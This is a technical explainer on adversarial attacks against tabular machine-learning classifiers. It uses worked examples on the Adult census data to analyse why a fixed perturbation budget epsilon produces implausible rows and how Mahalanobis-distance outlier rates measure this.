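# Outlier rates of adversarial examples on tabular data, and why a fixed perturbation budget can produce implausible rows

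## Tables, adversarial perturbations and the budget epsilon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows one in which a faint change across the picture turns the model's answer from "whale" to "turtle". Banks, hospitals and network operators keep much of their data in tables, with one row per customer, patient or connection and one column per recorded fact. Models that classify such rows are open to the same kind of attack, and *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) counts 53 studies that introduce or apply one.

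An attack can change a model's prediction but produce a row unlike anything in the table. Researchers measure how often this happens with the outlier rate, the share of adversarial rows that a statistical test flags as unlike the data. The rate depends a good deal on how the attack limits its changes. The usual limit is a single number, epsilon (ε), adopted from work on images.

### From a row to a vector

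The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) is a table that describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census in 14 columns. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. YData's *census report* (2024) is a statistical profile of 32,561 of those rows. The first row in its sample describes a 39-year-old man who works 40 hours a week in a clerical job ("Adm-clerical") and has a capital gain of $2,174.

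Neural networks train poorly when one column runs to 90 and another to 99,999, so practitioners rescale the numbers first. Min-max scaling subtracts the column's minimum and divides by its range, which puts every value between 0 and 1. Z-scoring subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Here is the clerk under both, with the size of a 0.1 step in the original units:

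| Column | Value | Range in the data | Min-max | Z-score | 0.1 after min-max | 0.1 after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 39 | 17 to 90 | 0.301 | 0.03 | 7.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Hours per week | 40 | 1 to 99 | 0.398 | −0.04 | 9.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Capital gain | $2,174 | $0 to $99,999 | 0.022 | 0.15 | $10,000 | $739 |

The size of a 0.1 step in a feature's original units depends on the scaling, and no single factor converts one scaling into the other. For age, the step under min-max scaling is about five times as large as under z-score scaling. For capital gain, it is more than thirteen times as large.

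Occupation has no natural numeric values. One-hot encoding replaces it with 14 columns, one per job, and for a clerk puts a 1 under "Adm-clerical" and a 0 under the other thirteen. Integer encoding keeps one column and numbers the jobs, for example alphabetically from 0 to 13. This is compact, but it invents an order in which "Armed-Forces" is the nearest neighbour of "Adm-clerical", and after min-max scaling a step of 0.1 is enough to move from one to the other. The benchmark *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses min-max scaling and one-hot encoding, which expands Adult from 14 columns to 105.

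### Measuring a change

Here x is the encoded row, y is its correct class and f is the model. An attack adds a perturbation δ, and the result x + δ is adversarial if f(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ is at most ε. A norm measures the size of δ. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one column. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it for images as a maximum budget that applies to each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

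If each of the clerk's 17 numbers (three numeric columns and 14 for occupation) moves by 0.1, the l-infinity norm of the change is 0.1 and the l2 norm is 0.41. If the clerk becomes a manager instead, one column falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so the l-infinity norm is 1 and the l2 norm is 1.41. Any l-infinity budget below 1 therefore excludes an ordinary change of job, while a budget of 0.1 allows an impossible row with 0.9 for clerk and 0.1 for manager.

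### Attacks that spend a fixed budget

The simplest input-space attack, meaning one that changes the columns directly, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from the model's loss J, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient of J gives, for each column, how fast the loss would rise if that column rose. FGSM keeps only the sign of each of these slopes and moves every column by the full budget:

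x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the clerk earns at most $50,000, and its loss rises with age, hours, capital gain and the "Exec-managerial" column and falls with the "Adm-clerical" column. With ε = 0.1 after min-max scaling, his age goes from 0.301 to 0.401, his hours from 0.398 to 0.498 and his capital gain from 0.022 to 0.122. In the original units, he is now 46.3 years old, works 49.8 hours a week and has a capital gain of $12,174. "Adm-clerical" drops to 0.9 and "Exec-managerial" rises to 0.1. The other twelve occupation columns move to 0.1 or −0.1, depending on the sign of the loss gradient for each column, unless the attacker clips negative values to 0.

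For logistic regression, which scores a row by a weighted sum of its columns, FGSM is exact: no other change within the same l-infinity budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that with n columns and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n, so a tiny ε can cause a large shift if n is large. The ImageNet pictures that Carlini and Wagner attacked have 299 × 299 × 3 numbers, about 268,000, while the Adult dataset has 105 columns after encoding. This is presumably one reason why budgets for tables are so much higher. TabAttackBench tests values from 0.01 to 1, and at 1 a column may cross its entire range.

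FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original row, but the gradient may change as the row is perturbed. The basic iterative method (BIM), introduced by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore takes many small FGSM steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. For a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the paper used 20 steps of size 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form made standard by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), does the same from a random starting point within the budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses for each image were similar, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients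 would do much better.

TabAttackBench runs both methods for ten steps of size ε/10. At ε = 0.1, each step would raise or lower the clerk's age by 0.73 years, and BIM would reach the edge of the budget only in columns where the gradient's sign stays the same for all ten steps.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

DeepFool has no fixed budget and instead looks for the smallest change, in l2 norm, that alters the predicted class. For a linear model with score f(x) = w·x + b and a class boundary at f(x) = 0, that change is δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖². Each column moves in proportion to its weight, so a column with a weight near zero barely changes, whereas FGSM would shift it by the full ε. For other models, DeepFool treats the model as linear near the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the predicted class changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to carry the input past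 the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled each image model on 90% of inputs. DeepFool's changes were around five times smaller on small images and at least ten times smaller on ImageNet.

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), where g is zero or less exactly when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A larger c gives success more weight relative to closeness, so the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. The resulting changes are small enough that rounding can undo some of them, a problem coarser attacks can mostly ignore. Pixel intensities are whole numbers, and Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their examples, which they could repair by adjusting one pixel at a time. In a table, if the attack changes an age from 39 to 39.3, rounding to whole years removes that change.

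He and colleagues call FGSM, BIM and PGD bounded attacks, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner unbounded ones. The names can mislead, since the unbounded attacks usually make the smaller changes. DeepFool stops once it has moved a row just past the decision boundary. FGSM moves a row the full ε even if a tenth would have been enough to cross the boundary, so the row's distance from the original is largely the researcher's choice.

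### The models under attack

Studies of tabular attacks use a handful of model families:

- Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability.
- A multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network, several layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them.
- A soft decision tree sends each row down both branches of every fork, in proportions that vary smoothly with the columns.
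- Tabular transformers, such as TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, borrow the attention mechanism of language models to relate columns to one another.
- Boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

The newest transformers, TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained foundation models that take the labelled rows of a new table as context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found both easy to fool. Boosted trees need attacks that don't rely on the model's gradient, which is zero almost everywhere because the output is constant between splits. An attacker can instead query the model repeatedly, or build the adversarial row on another model and hope that it also fools the trees.

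### Why one epsilon suits pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for the l-infinity budget on the precision of image data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. Their best-known example uses ε = 0.007, about the smallest step the image format can record. They also defended a budget as large as 0.25 for handwritten digits, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the result. Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 out of 255 because viewers see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

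All of this relies on pixels sharing one unit and one range, and on a viewer who can look at the result. If the viewer sees no difference, the correct answer has not changed, so the model's new answer must be wrong. Even for images, distance in these norms only loosely matches visible difference. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same but is far from the original in any of them. Still, the match is close enough to be useful.

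The columns of a table can be in different units, such as years, hours and dollars. Scaling puts them in a common range, but the same step still means something different in each column. A few extreme values can also set the range. In the Adult dataset, capital gain runs to $99,999 because 159 people have exactly that value. The next highest value is $41,310, and 91.7% of people have zero. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an equal step matters more in a column whose values lie close together.

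The human viewer who judges an adversarial image is harder to replace for tables. He et al. set an FGSM image of a koala beside an FGSM diabetes record and observe that anyone can spot the changed numbers in the record. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet et al., 2019) takes nearly the opposite view, that tables are hard to read and only an expert can tell whether one has been altered. Both seem right about different situations. Anyone can see the changed digits when the original row is alongside, but judging an altered row on its own requires some knowledge of what rows normally look like. Nobody can confirm the correct label just by looking at the altered row, either. If the clerk's row is changed to show $12,174 in capital gains, a model that then predicts an income above $50,000 may not be making a mistake.

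Fixed budgets are still in use. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies l-infinity budgets of up to 0.5 to standardised columns of network-traffic data, with the caveat that a successful change may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. It also tests random noise with the same budget as a control. On one of its two datasets, noise at the larger budgets fooled TabICL almost as often as the optimised attack did, so changes of that size can hardly be considered slight.

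### LowProFool

Ballet and colleagues made the first attempt to adapt the norm to tables. Their example is a loan applicant who falsifies a form and wants a bank's expert not to notice. The expert will check income closely and the number of pets hardly at all, so the applicant should falsify the columns that get the least scrutiny. Their attack, LowProFool, multiplies each column's change by an importance weight before taking the norm, and minimises the sum of this weighted norm and the model's loss for the desired answer. Each weight is the strength of the column's correlation with the outcome, used as a proxy for the expert's judgement. They clipped every column to the range found in the data and dropped categorical columns without a natural order.

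LowProFool's attack success rate, the share of rows on which it fooled a neural network, was almost 95% on three of four credit datasets and 86% on the fourth. DeepFool's rate was about 100%, and FGSM's ranged from 0% to 59%. LowProFool's changes were 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's in the plain l2 norm but shorter in the weighted norm, as one would expect of an attack that minimises the weighted norm. No expert examined the changed rows.

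### Three things called "realistic"

Closeness is measured by a norm, as the distance between the new row and the original. Rule validity means that the row obeys the stated rules of its table. For example, exactly one occupation is active, ages are whole numbers, a total equals the sum of its parts, and columns an attacker could not alter stay unchanged. Distributional plausibility means that the row lies where the data has appreciable density or, less formally, that the census contains people like this. Authors define these terms slightly differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for instance, include a domain expert's expectations in plausibility.

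A row can easily have some of the properties of closeness, validity and plausibility without having all three. The row that is nine-tenths clerk is close to the original but breaks a rule. A row for a 90-year-old who works 99 hours a week breaks no rule of Adult, where both values occur, but would be very unusual. The second row in YData's sample describes a 50-year-old self-employed manager who works 13 hours a week. It is valid and, because it is real, plausible enough, but its distance from the clerk's row is 1.0 in the l-infinity norm.

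A row that has been repaired to be valid can still be implausible. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested a CatBoost model with a tool that can round whole-number columns after an attack and, within each categorical feature, set the highest value to 1 and the rest to 0. If the same repair is applied to the FGSM version of the clerk, he is 46, works 50 hours (rounding takes this column slightly over the budget) and has gained $12,174. His occupation returns to "Adm-clerical" because 0.9 is higher than 0.1, and the same would happen at any ε below 0.5. The row now obeys those rules and is still about 0.1 from where it started. How common such a clerk is depends on the other rows of the table, so tests of plausibility such as the Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the centre of the data that allows for spread and correlation,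 need the whole dataset.

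## How a fixed step takes a row out of the data: a worked example

The census clerk's row may still look like census data after an attack with one budget but not after an attack with a larger one. The budget at which this changes depends on how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. The usual measure of how far a row lies from the rest of the data is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for both.

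### The distance, the threshold and the outlier rate

In a table with one column, a row's Mahalanobis distance is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A 66-year-old in Adult is two standard deviations above the average age, so the distance is 2. With more columns the formula is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the row of column means, the centre of the data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each column and, for each pair of columns, a number for how strongly they rise and fall together. If no two columns are correlated, the formula amounts to z-scoring each column, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

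If the data are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve in every direction, D² follows the chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are columns. The test usually flags a row if D² exceeds the 95% quantile of that distribution, as it does for 5% of Gaussian rows. This threshold is 3.84 for one column, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three. Equivalently, the test can compare D with the square root of the threshold, which is 2.45 for two columns. The 95% level is a convention, and *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) uses 97.5%, which raises the two-column threshold for D² to 7.38.

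An outlier rate needs a baseline, which is the clean outlier rate: the share of unaltered rows that the same test flags.

Here is the clerk again, with his three numeric columns treated as uncorrelated and every column raised by the full budget after min-max scaling:

| Budget | Age | Hours per week | Capital gain | D² (threshold 7.81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 40 | $2,174 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 46.3 | 49.8 | $12,174 | 3.2 |
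| 0.3 | 60.9 | 69.4 | $32,174 | 25.9 |

At 0.1 the test passes him. At 0.3 it flags him, and capital gain accounts for 17.7 of the 25.9.

Published versions of the test differ in ways that are easy to miss. TabAttackBench correctly compares D with the square root of the quantile, but its printed formula measures the distance from the altered row to the original row, while its text describes a distance from the data's distribution. The results suggest that the code follows the text. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved rows by an average l2 distance of only 0.00 to 0.07, depending on the model. Steps that small would hardly ever cross the threshold on their own, yet the outlier rates were 6% to 9%.

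The formula printed in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compares D with the quantile instead of its square root. The paper computes D on a generative model's compressed representation of each row, which has 8 or 16 dimensions. For 16 dimensions the limit on D should be 5.1, but the printed formula gives 26.3, which Gaussian data would practically never exceed. The error may be only in the notation. Some authors define the Mahalanobis distance without a square root, as *Multivariate cumulants in outlier detection for financial data analysis* (2018) does, and the quantile is then the right limit. But if the code follows the printed formula, the test is far more lenient than a 95% test, and readers can't compare its outlier rates with those of TabAttackBench.

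### What a step adds

When an attack adds a perturbation δ to a row x, the squared distance becomes

D²(x + δ) = D²(x) + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ + 2(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The term δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the squared length of the step, measured against the spread of the data, so it is never negative. The term with the factor 2 is positive if the step leads away from the centre and negative if it leads back. For a row that starts at the centre, only δᵀΣ⁻¹δ remains, so the centre is a convenient place to begin.

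The examples below use made-up columns, and their numbers are calculated from these definitions, not taken from a published experiment. They use the two benchmarks' budgets for FGSM and PGD, which are 0.3 on min-max-scaled columns in TabAttackBench and 0.5 on z-scored columns in the study by He, Stevens and colleagues.

### Columns that rise and fall together

Take two z-scored columns with a correlation of 0.95, for instance people's height and arm span, and a budget of 0.5. For two such columns with correlation ρ,

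D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the attack raises both columns by 0.5 from the centre. The numerator is 0.25 − 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.025, the denominator is 0.0975, and D² is 0.26. The row now describes a slightly larger person. Now suppose the attack raises height by 0.5 and lowers arm span by 0.5. The 0.475 changes sign, the numerator becomes 0.975, and D² is 10, well past the threshold of 5.99. The two steps are the same size in both the l-infinity norm (0.5) and the l2 norm (0.71).

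The difference comes from the shape of the data, which form a long, thin ellipse. Along the ellipse the standard deviation is 1.40, and across it only 0.22. A step of length 0.71 is therefore half a standard deviation in one direction and more than three in the other. How much this matters depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | D² after moving both columns up | D² after moving them apart |
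|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 50 |

A step from the centre that moves the two columns in opposite directions crosses the threshold once the correlation exceeds about 0.92. Correlation also raises the mean of the two outcomes. At a correlation of 0.95 the mean is 5.1, about ten times the figure for uncorrelated columns, so an attack that ignores correlations will generally push rows further out when the columns are correlated.

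FGSM can break the pattern because it chooses the direction of each column's change from the sign of the loss gradient. For logistic regression, that sign depends on the column's weight and the row's class. Strongly correlated columns can easily have weights of opposite sign, since the model's predictions on real rows depend mostly on their combined effect. FGSM then moves the columns in opposite directions, each by the full budget.

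Attacks without a fixed budget can also produce implausible rows. In their study of imperceptibility, He and colleagues describe a COMPAS row in which DeepFool changed a defendant's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "Greater than 45". In another row, the category changed along with the age, which they consider most likely a coincidence.

### Columns with little spread

Min-max scaling gives every column the same range but not the same standard deviation. If a column's standard deviation is 0.1 after scaling, a step of 0.3 is three standard deviations and adds 9 to the squared distance of a row at the centre. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same step adds 1. For the three columns of the clerk's row, a step of 0.3 is 1.6 standard deviations for age, 2.4 for working hours and 4.1 for capital gain.

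The problem is worse in yes/no columns where "yes" is rare. If a fraction p of the rows have a 1 in a 0/1 column, the column's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For p = 0.01 that is 0.0995, so a step of 0.3 is again about three standard deviations and adds about 9 to the squared distance. In a balanced column, with p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the same step adds only 0.36.

Z-scoring makes a step of 0.5 equal to half a standard deviation in every column it is applied to. But He, Stevens and colleagues z-score only the numeric columns and leave yes/no columns as 0 and 1. In a yes/no column where 1% of the values are 1, a step of 0.5 is five standard deviations and adds 25 to the squared distance, a hundred times what the same step adds in a numeric column.

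He et al. report a related quantity called "sensitivity", which measures the change in each numeric column in units of that column's standard deviation. With a budget of 0.3 on both tables, FGSM's sensitivity against logistic regression was 1.12 on a table of German credit applicants and 2.82 on COMPAS. Sensitivity was higher on COMPAS because the same budget was a larger step relative to the spread of its columns. The number of columns doesn't explain the gap, since the German table has five numeric columns and COMPAS has four.

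### One-hot columns and a matrix with no inverse

One-hot encoding builds an exact dependence into the table. The clerk's 14 occupation columns always sum to 1, so any 13 of them determine the last. The data therefore have no variance in the direction that changes the sum. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance in each direction, which here would mean dividing by zero, so the inverse doesn't exist and the software has to use something else in its place.

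The smallest case shows what is at stake. Take a category with two equally common values, encoded as two columns that are always (1, 0) or (0, 1). A step of (+0.3, −0.3) keeps the sum at 1, and a step of (+0.3, +0.3) raises it to 1.6, which no real row has. Programmers commonly choose between two repairs. A pseudo-inverse gives directions without variance a weight of zero. A ridge term adds a small number to the diagonal of Σ, so that every direction has at least a little variance. The contribution of the step to D² is then as follows:

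| Step | Sum afterwards | Pseudo-inverse | Ridge of 0.01 | Ridge of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.3, −0.3) | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| (+0.3, +0.3) | 1.6 | 0 | 18 | 180,000 |

The step that produces an impossible row adds nothing to D² with a pseudo-inverse, but with a tiny ridge term it adds more than everything else in the row. An FGSM attack on the clerk might raise nine of the 14 occupation columns by 0.1 and lower the other five by the same amount. The sum would then be 1.4, and a ridge of one millionth would add about 11,400 to D², even though the budget looked modest. A study that reports an outlier rate for one-hot data without stating which repair it used omits a choice that could decide the result.

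Costa and Hennig (2026), in *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data*, repair the covariance matrix by mixing it with the identity matrix, which gets weight λ. They choose the smallest λ for which the largest variance in any direction is at most 50 times the smallest, and never go above one half. In the two-column example, this rule would give a λ of about 0.01, and the step that breaks the sum would add about 18. Costa and Hennig say that in their experience such a repair is essential for mixed data, although it removes a useful property of the distance, which otherwise stays the same when the columns are rescaled or recombined. Their method covers numeric, yes/no and ordered columns, but not occupation, which has no order.

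The dependence also affects the threshold. Of the 105 columns in TabAttackBench's version of Adult, 99 encode eight categorical features. The columns for each of these features have a fixed sum, so the rows vary in at most 97 directions. The 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution is 129.9 for 105 degrees of freedom and 121.0 for 97. A test that uses a pseudo-inverse with the 105-column threshold would flag about 1.4% of Gaussian rows instead of 5%.

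Rounding to whole categories restores the original category whenever ε is below 0.5, as with the clerk's occupation. The category columns in the final row are therefore unchanged, even if the attack altered the model's output before rounding. This appears to have happened when He and colleagues attacked 6,513 Adult rows with a budget of 0.3. FGSM and PGD changed race, sex or marital status in none of them, for any of the three models. DeepFool, which has no such cap, changed marital status in 1,096 rows and race in 648 when it attacked a multilayer perceptron. He and colleagues warn against treating the FGSM and PGD result as a strength of those methods, since the encoding made them incapable of changing these columns.

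Rounding leaves the category unchanged when ε is below 0.5, but above 0.5 the category can switch completely. With ε = 0.6, the active column may fall to 0.4 while several others rise to 0.6, and the software then has to break the tie, often by choosing the first of them. The repaired row obeys the one-hot rule but may belong to a rare category. When the squared distance is computed with a pseudo-inverse, a category with share p contributes 1/p − 1 to it, which is 1 for a category that covers half the rows and 99 for one that covers 1%.

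An FGSM step with a budget of exactly 0.5, as in the study by He, Stevens and colleagues, can move a value in a yes/no column to 0.5. Python's standard rounding sends 0.5 to 0, so the step could turn a 1 into a 0 but not a 0 into a 1.

### Many small steps at once

A fixed step stands out more as the number of columns grows, even in a table without correlations, rare categories or one-hot blocks. If d uncorrelated z-scored columns each move by ε, the step adds ε²d to the squared distance, or 0.25 per column when ε = 0.5.

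The squared distance of a clean row averages d, the number of columns, and the threshold is higher by roughly 1.645 × √(2d). This gap, the slack, grows with the square root of d, while the amount the step adds grows in proportion to d, so with enough columns the addition exceeds the slack. With ε = 0.5, this happens at about 87 columns by this approximation and at 95 by the exact chi-square quantile.

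The table below assumes Gaussian columns and a step of 0.5 in every column, in a direction unrelated to the row's position:

| Columns | Threshold for D² | Slack above d | Added by the step | Share of rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 14% |
| 50 | 67.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 95 | 118.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 48% |
| 200 | 234.0 | 34.0 | 50 | 74% |
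| 500 | 553.1 | 53.1 | 125 | 97% |

In these rows, no column has shifted by more than half a standard deviation, and a shift that small would not stand out on its own. But in a wide table, a row in which every column has shifted by that much is rare.

By the same approximation, the crossing point is about 5.4/ε⁴ columns, so halving the budget ε multiplies it by 16. It is roughly 670 columns for ε = 0.3 and 54,000 for ε = 0.1. With 100 columns and ε = 0.1, the test flags about 5.8% of the altered rows and 5% of the clean ones. This difference is almost impossible to detect one row at a time, but a test on a whole batch may still detect the shift the rows share.

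Real attacks may produce somewhat fewer outliers than these figures suggest, because pushing a row towards the other class often moves it back towards the centre, which makes the direction-dependent term in D² negative. If a test instead measured the distance from the altered row to the original, as the formula printed in TabAttackBench does, the step would have to exceed the entire threshold, not just the slack, to make the row an outlier. For uncorrelated z-scored columns, a step of 0.25 per column never does, however many columns the table has.

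He, Stevens and colleagues found outlier rates from 0% to 100% with a single epsilon, which is unsurprising because tables differ in correlation, spread, encoding and width.

### The empty middle

A row can also be implausible because it is too close to the centre. Suppose a z-scored column, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has two equal clusters around −0.98 and +0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A value of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, but practically no row has that value because it lies almost five within-cluster standard deviations from either cluster's mean.

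If an attack moves a row from the middle of the upper cluster inwards by 0.5, to 0.48, its squared distance falls from 0.96 to 0.23. The row therefore counts as more typical under the test, even though it is now two and a half standard deviations from its own cluster's mean.

Yes/no columns are an extreme case of two clusters. In a balanced one, the centre is 0.5, a value no real row can have. A row at the centre of the Adult dataset would have a distance of zero, but it would describe an impossible person, aged 38.6, with a small fraction of every occupation and a capital gain of about $1,100, when most people in the table have no gain.

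Costa and Hennig acknowledge a limitation of defining outliers by their distance from a mean. They note that when data form clear clusters, a researcher may also want to count the points between them as outliers. In asymmetric data, a deviation in one direction may be ordinary while an equal deviation in the other is unusual. A low outlier rate therefore means that few rows are far from the mean, but the rows may still not be close to any real ones.

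### How often the test flags clean rows

The threshold flags 5% of clean rows if the data are Gaussian and the estimates of μ and Σ are good, but few tables are Gaussian. Costa and Hennig argue that the Gaussian distribution can still serve as a "calibration device rather than an assumption": the test then flags rows that are further from the mean than expected under a Gaussian, whatever the real distribution. This is a coherent definition of an outlier, but 5% is no longer the expected share of clean rows above the threshold. *Multivariate cumulants in outlier detection for financial data analysis* also cautions that the chi-square percentile has no straightforward interpretation when the data aren't Gaussian.

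The one-column test's errors can be hard to see in a skewed column. In an exponential distribution, for example, small values are common and large ones increasingly rare, as with waiting times. The test flags 5.2% of rows in such a column, which looks well calibrated, but all of them are at the high end. It can't flag any at the low end because the lowest possible value is only one standard deviation below the mean. With many independent columns of this kind, the clean outlier rate approaches 20%.

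Rare categories can distort the rate much more. In a table of 50 independent yes/no columns, each equal to 1 in 1% of the rows, a single 1 adds 99 to a row's squared distance, and the threshold for 50 columns is 67.5. The test therefore flags every row that contains a 1, which is 39% of the clean rows. After an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3, the outlier rate is 100% without rounding. With rounding, every row returns to its original values and the rate is 39%. Someone who saw only the 39% might wrongly conclude that the attack had pushed many of the rows out of the data.

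On Adult, He and colleagues report average l2 distances of at most 0.13 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and outlier rates of 14% to 34%. Rows that have barely moved should be flagged about as often as clean rows, so the test probably flags well over 5% of clean Adult rows. They don't report the clean rate, which would confirm or rule this out. Narrow columns might explain some of the outliers, since even a short step can be large relative to a very small spread.

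The size of the dataset matters too. *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (2026) examines how inaccurate theoretical cutoffs are when there are few rows and extreme values are common. In one setting with 50 rows, the cutoff for the squared distance had to be about 1.51 times the theoretical value. A standard correction to the covariance matrix reduced the factor only to 1.46.

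### Robust estimates of the centre and spread

The table's own outliers create the opposite problem. They inflate the covariance matrix, which makes other unusual rows look ordinary. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* illustrates the remedy with five measurements, one of them grossly wrong. In a sample of five, no value can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value pulls the mean toward itself and increases the standard deviation, so a common cutoff of 2.5 can never flag the wrong value. That value scored 1,277.5 when its distance was measured from the median, in units based on the median absolute deviation.

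The usual robust method for several columns is the minimum covariance determinant. It uses the subset of a given size, at least half of the rows, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most compact one. The mean and covariance of that subset, after a scaling correction, replace μ and Σ. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the standard algorithm starts from a random one, computes every row's distance from it, keeps the closest rows as the new subset and repeats until the subset stops changing. It does this from many starting points. In *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), the method found seven clear outliers in a table of wines with 13 columns, where the ordinary distance flagged none. According to the same paper, the chi-square cutoff "often flags too many observations as outlying" when applied to robust distances.

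Without changes, the method works poorly on tables with mixed column types. In Adult, a subset of 75% of the rows could consist entirely of people without capital gains. The variance of the capital-gain column would then be zero, and so would the determinant, which is the minimum the algorithm looks for. Everyone with a capital gain, including the unaltered clerk, would be infinitely far away. Costa and Hennig describe the same problem for yes/no and ordered columns in which one value dominates, and recommend a subset of at least 75% of the rows to make it less likely.

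Their own approach treats each ordered category as an interval on a hidden bell curve and replaces it with the expected hidden value, given the rest of the row. They also tried a shortcut that assigns each category a fixed score and then runs the standard method. In some simulations, the shortcut gave clean rows distances that were too large and classified a number of them as outliers. On simulated data with four numeric columns, four ordered columns and no outliers, the large distances from the full approach closely matched the chi-square distribution. The simulated data followed the model the method assumes, so real tables may fit less well.

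Costa and Hennig also set a much stricter threshold than the attack studies. They choose it so that a clean table has only a 5% chance of producing any false alarms, which for 100 rows means a level of 0.05% per row. At 5% per row, by contrast, a test on 6,513 Gaussian rows would flag about 326 of them. That is tolerable for comparing rates, but it makes a flag weak evidence that a particular row is an outlier.

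Other methods account for skewness directly, such as the adjusted outlyingness measure that *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) uses on insurance claims. This measure compares a value's distance from the median with the length of a boxplot whisker adjusted for skewness. In a column with a long upper tail, the upper whisker is longer, so a high value counts as less extreme than a low value equally far from the median.

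A study that only needs a fair comparison can use a simpler remedy and set the threshold from the data. *Predicting BVD Re-emergence in Irish Cattle From Highly Imbalanced Herd-Level Data* (2025), which looks for herds at risk of a viral disease, describes setting the cutoff from the distances observed in the training data instead of the chi-square table. An attack study could compute D for clean rows that were not used to estimate μ and Σ, then set the threshold at the value that 5% of them exceed. Close to 5% of new clean rows from the same source would then count as outliers, whatever the shape of the data. The problem of the empty middle remains, because moving the threshold does not change the order of the distances.

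## One budget on six datasets: outlier rates from 0% to 100%

He, Stevens and colleagues ran the FGSM and PGD attacks on six datasets with the same perturbation budget. The outlier test flagged almost none of the adversarial rows on two datasets and almost all of them on two others. In their paper, published in *Applied Soft Computing*, they use these figures to argue for attacks that change a compressed code for each row instead of its columns. They also introduce the in-distribution success rate (IDSR), a score that combines fooling the model with passing the outlier test.

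### Six tables, three models

Adult is the census table from the earlier examples, used here with 12 of its columns. Phishing describes websites by their addresses and content, German describes loan applicants, and Electricity holds market data for predicting price changes. PenDigits records the pen coordinates of handwritten digits, and Covertype has map data for predicting which kind of forest grows on a plot.

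| Dataset | Rows | Numeric columns | Categorical columns (yes/no among them) | Classes | Length of the latent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 4 | 8 (1) | 2 | 16 |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 57 | 29 (28) | 2 | 16 |
| German | 1,000 | 8 | 11 (2) | 2 | 8 |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 7 | 1 (0) | 2 | 8 |
| PenDigits | 10,992 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 10 | 44 (44) | 7 | 16 |

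The paper lists 54 categorical columns for Covertype, but the dataset has 54 columns, 10 of them numeric, so only 44 are categorical.

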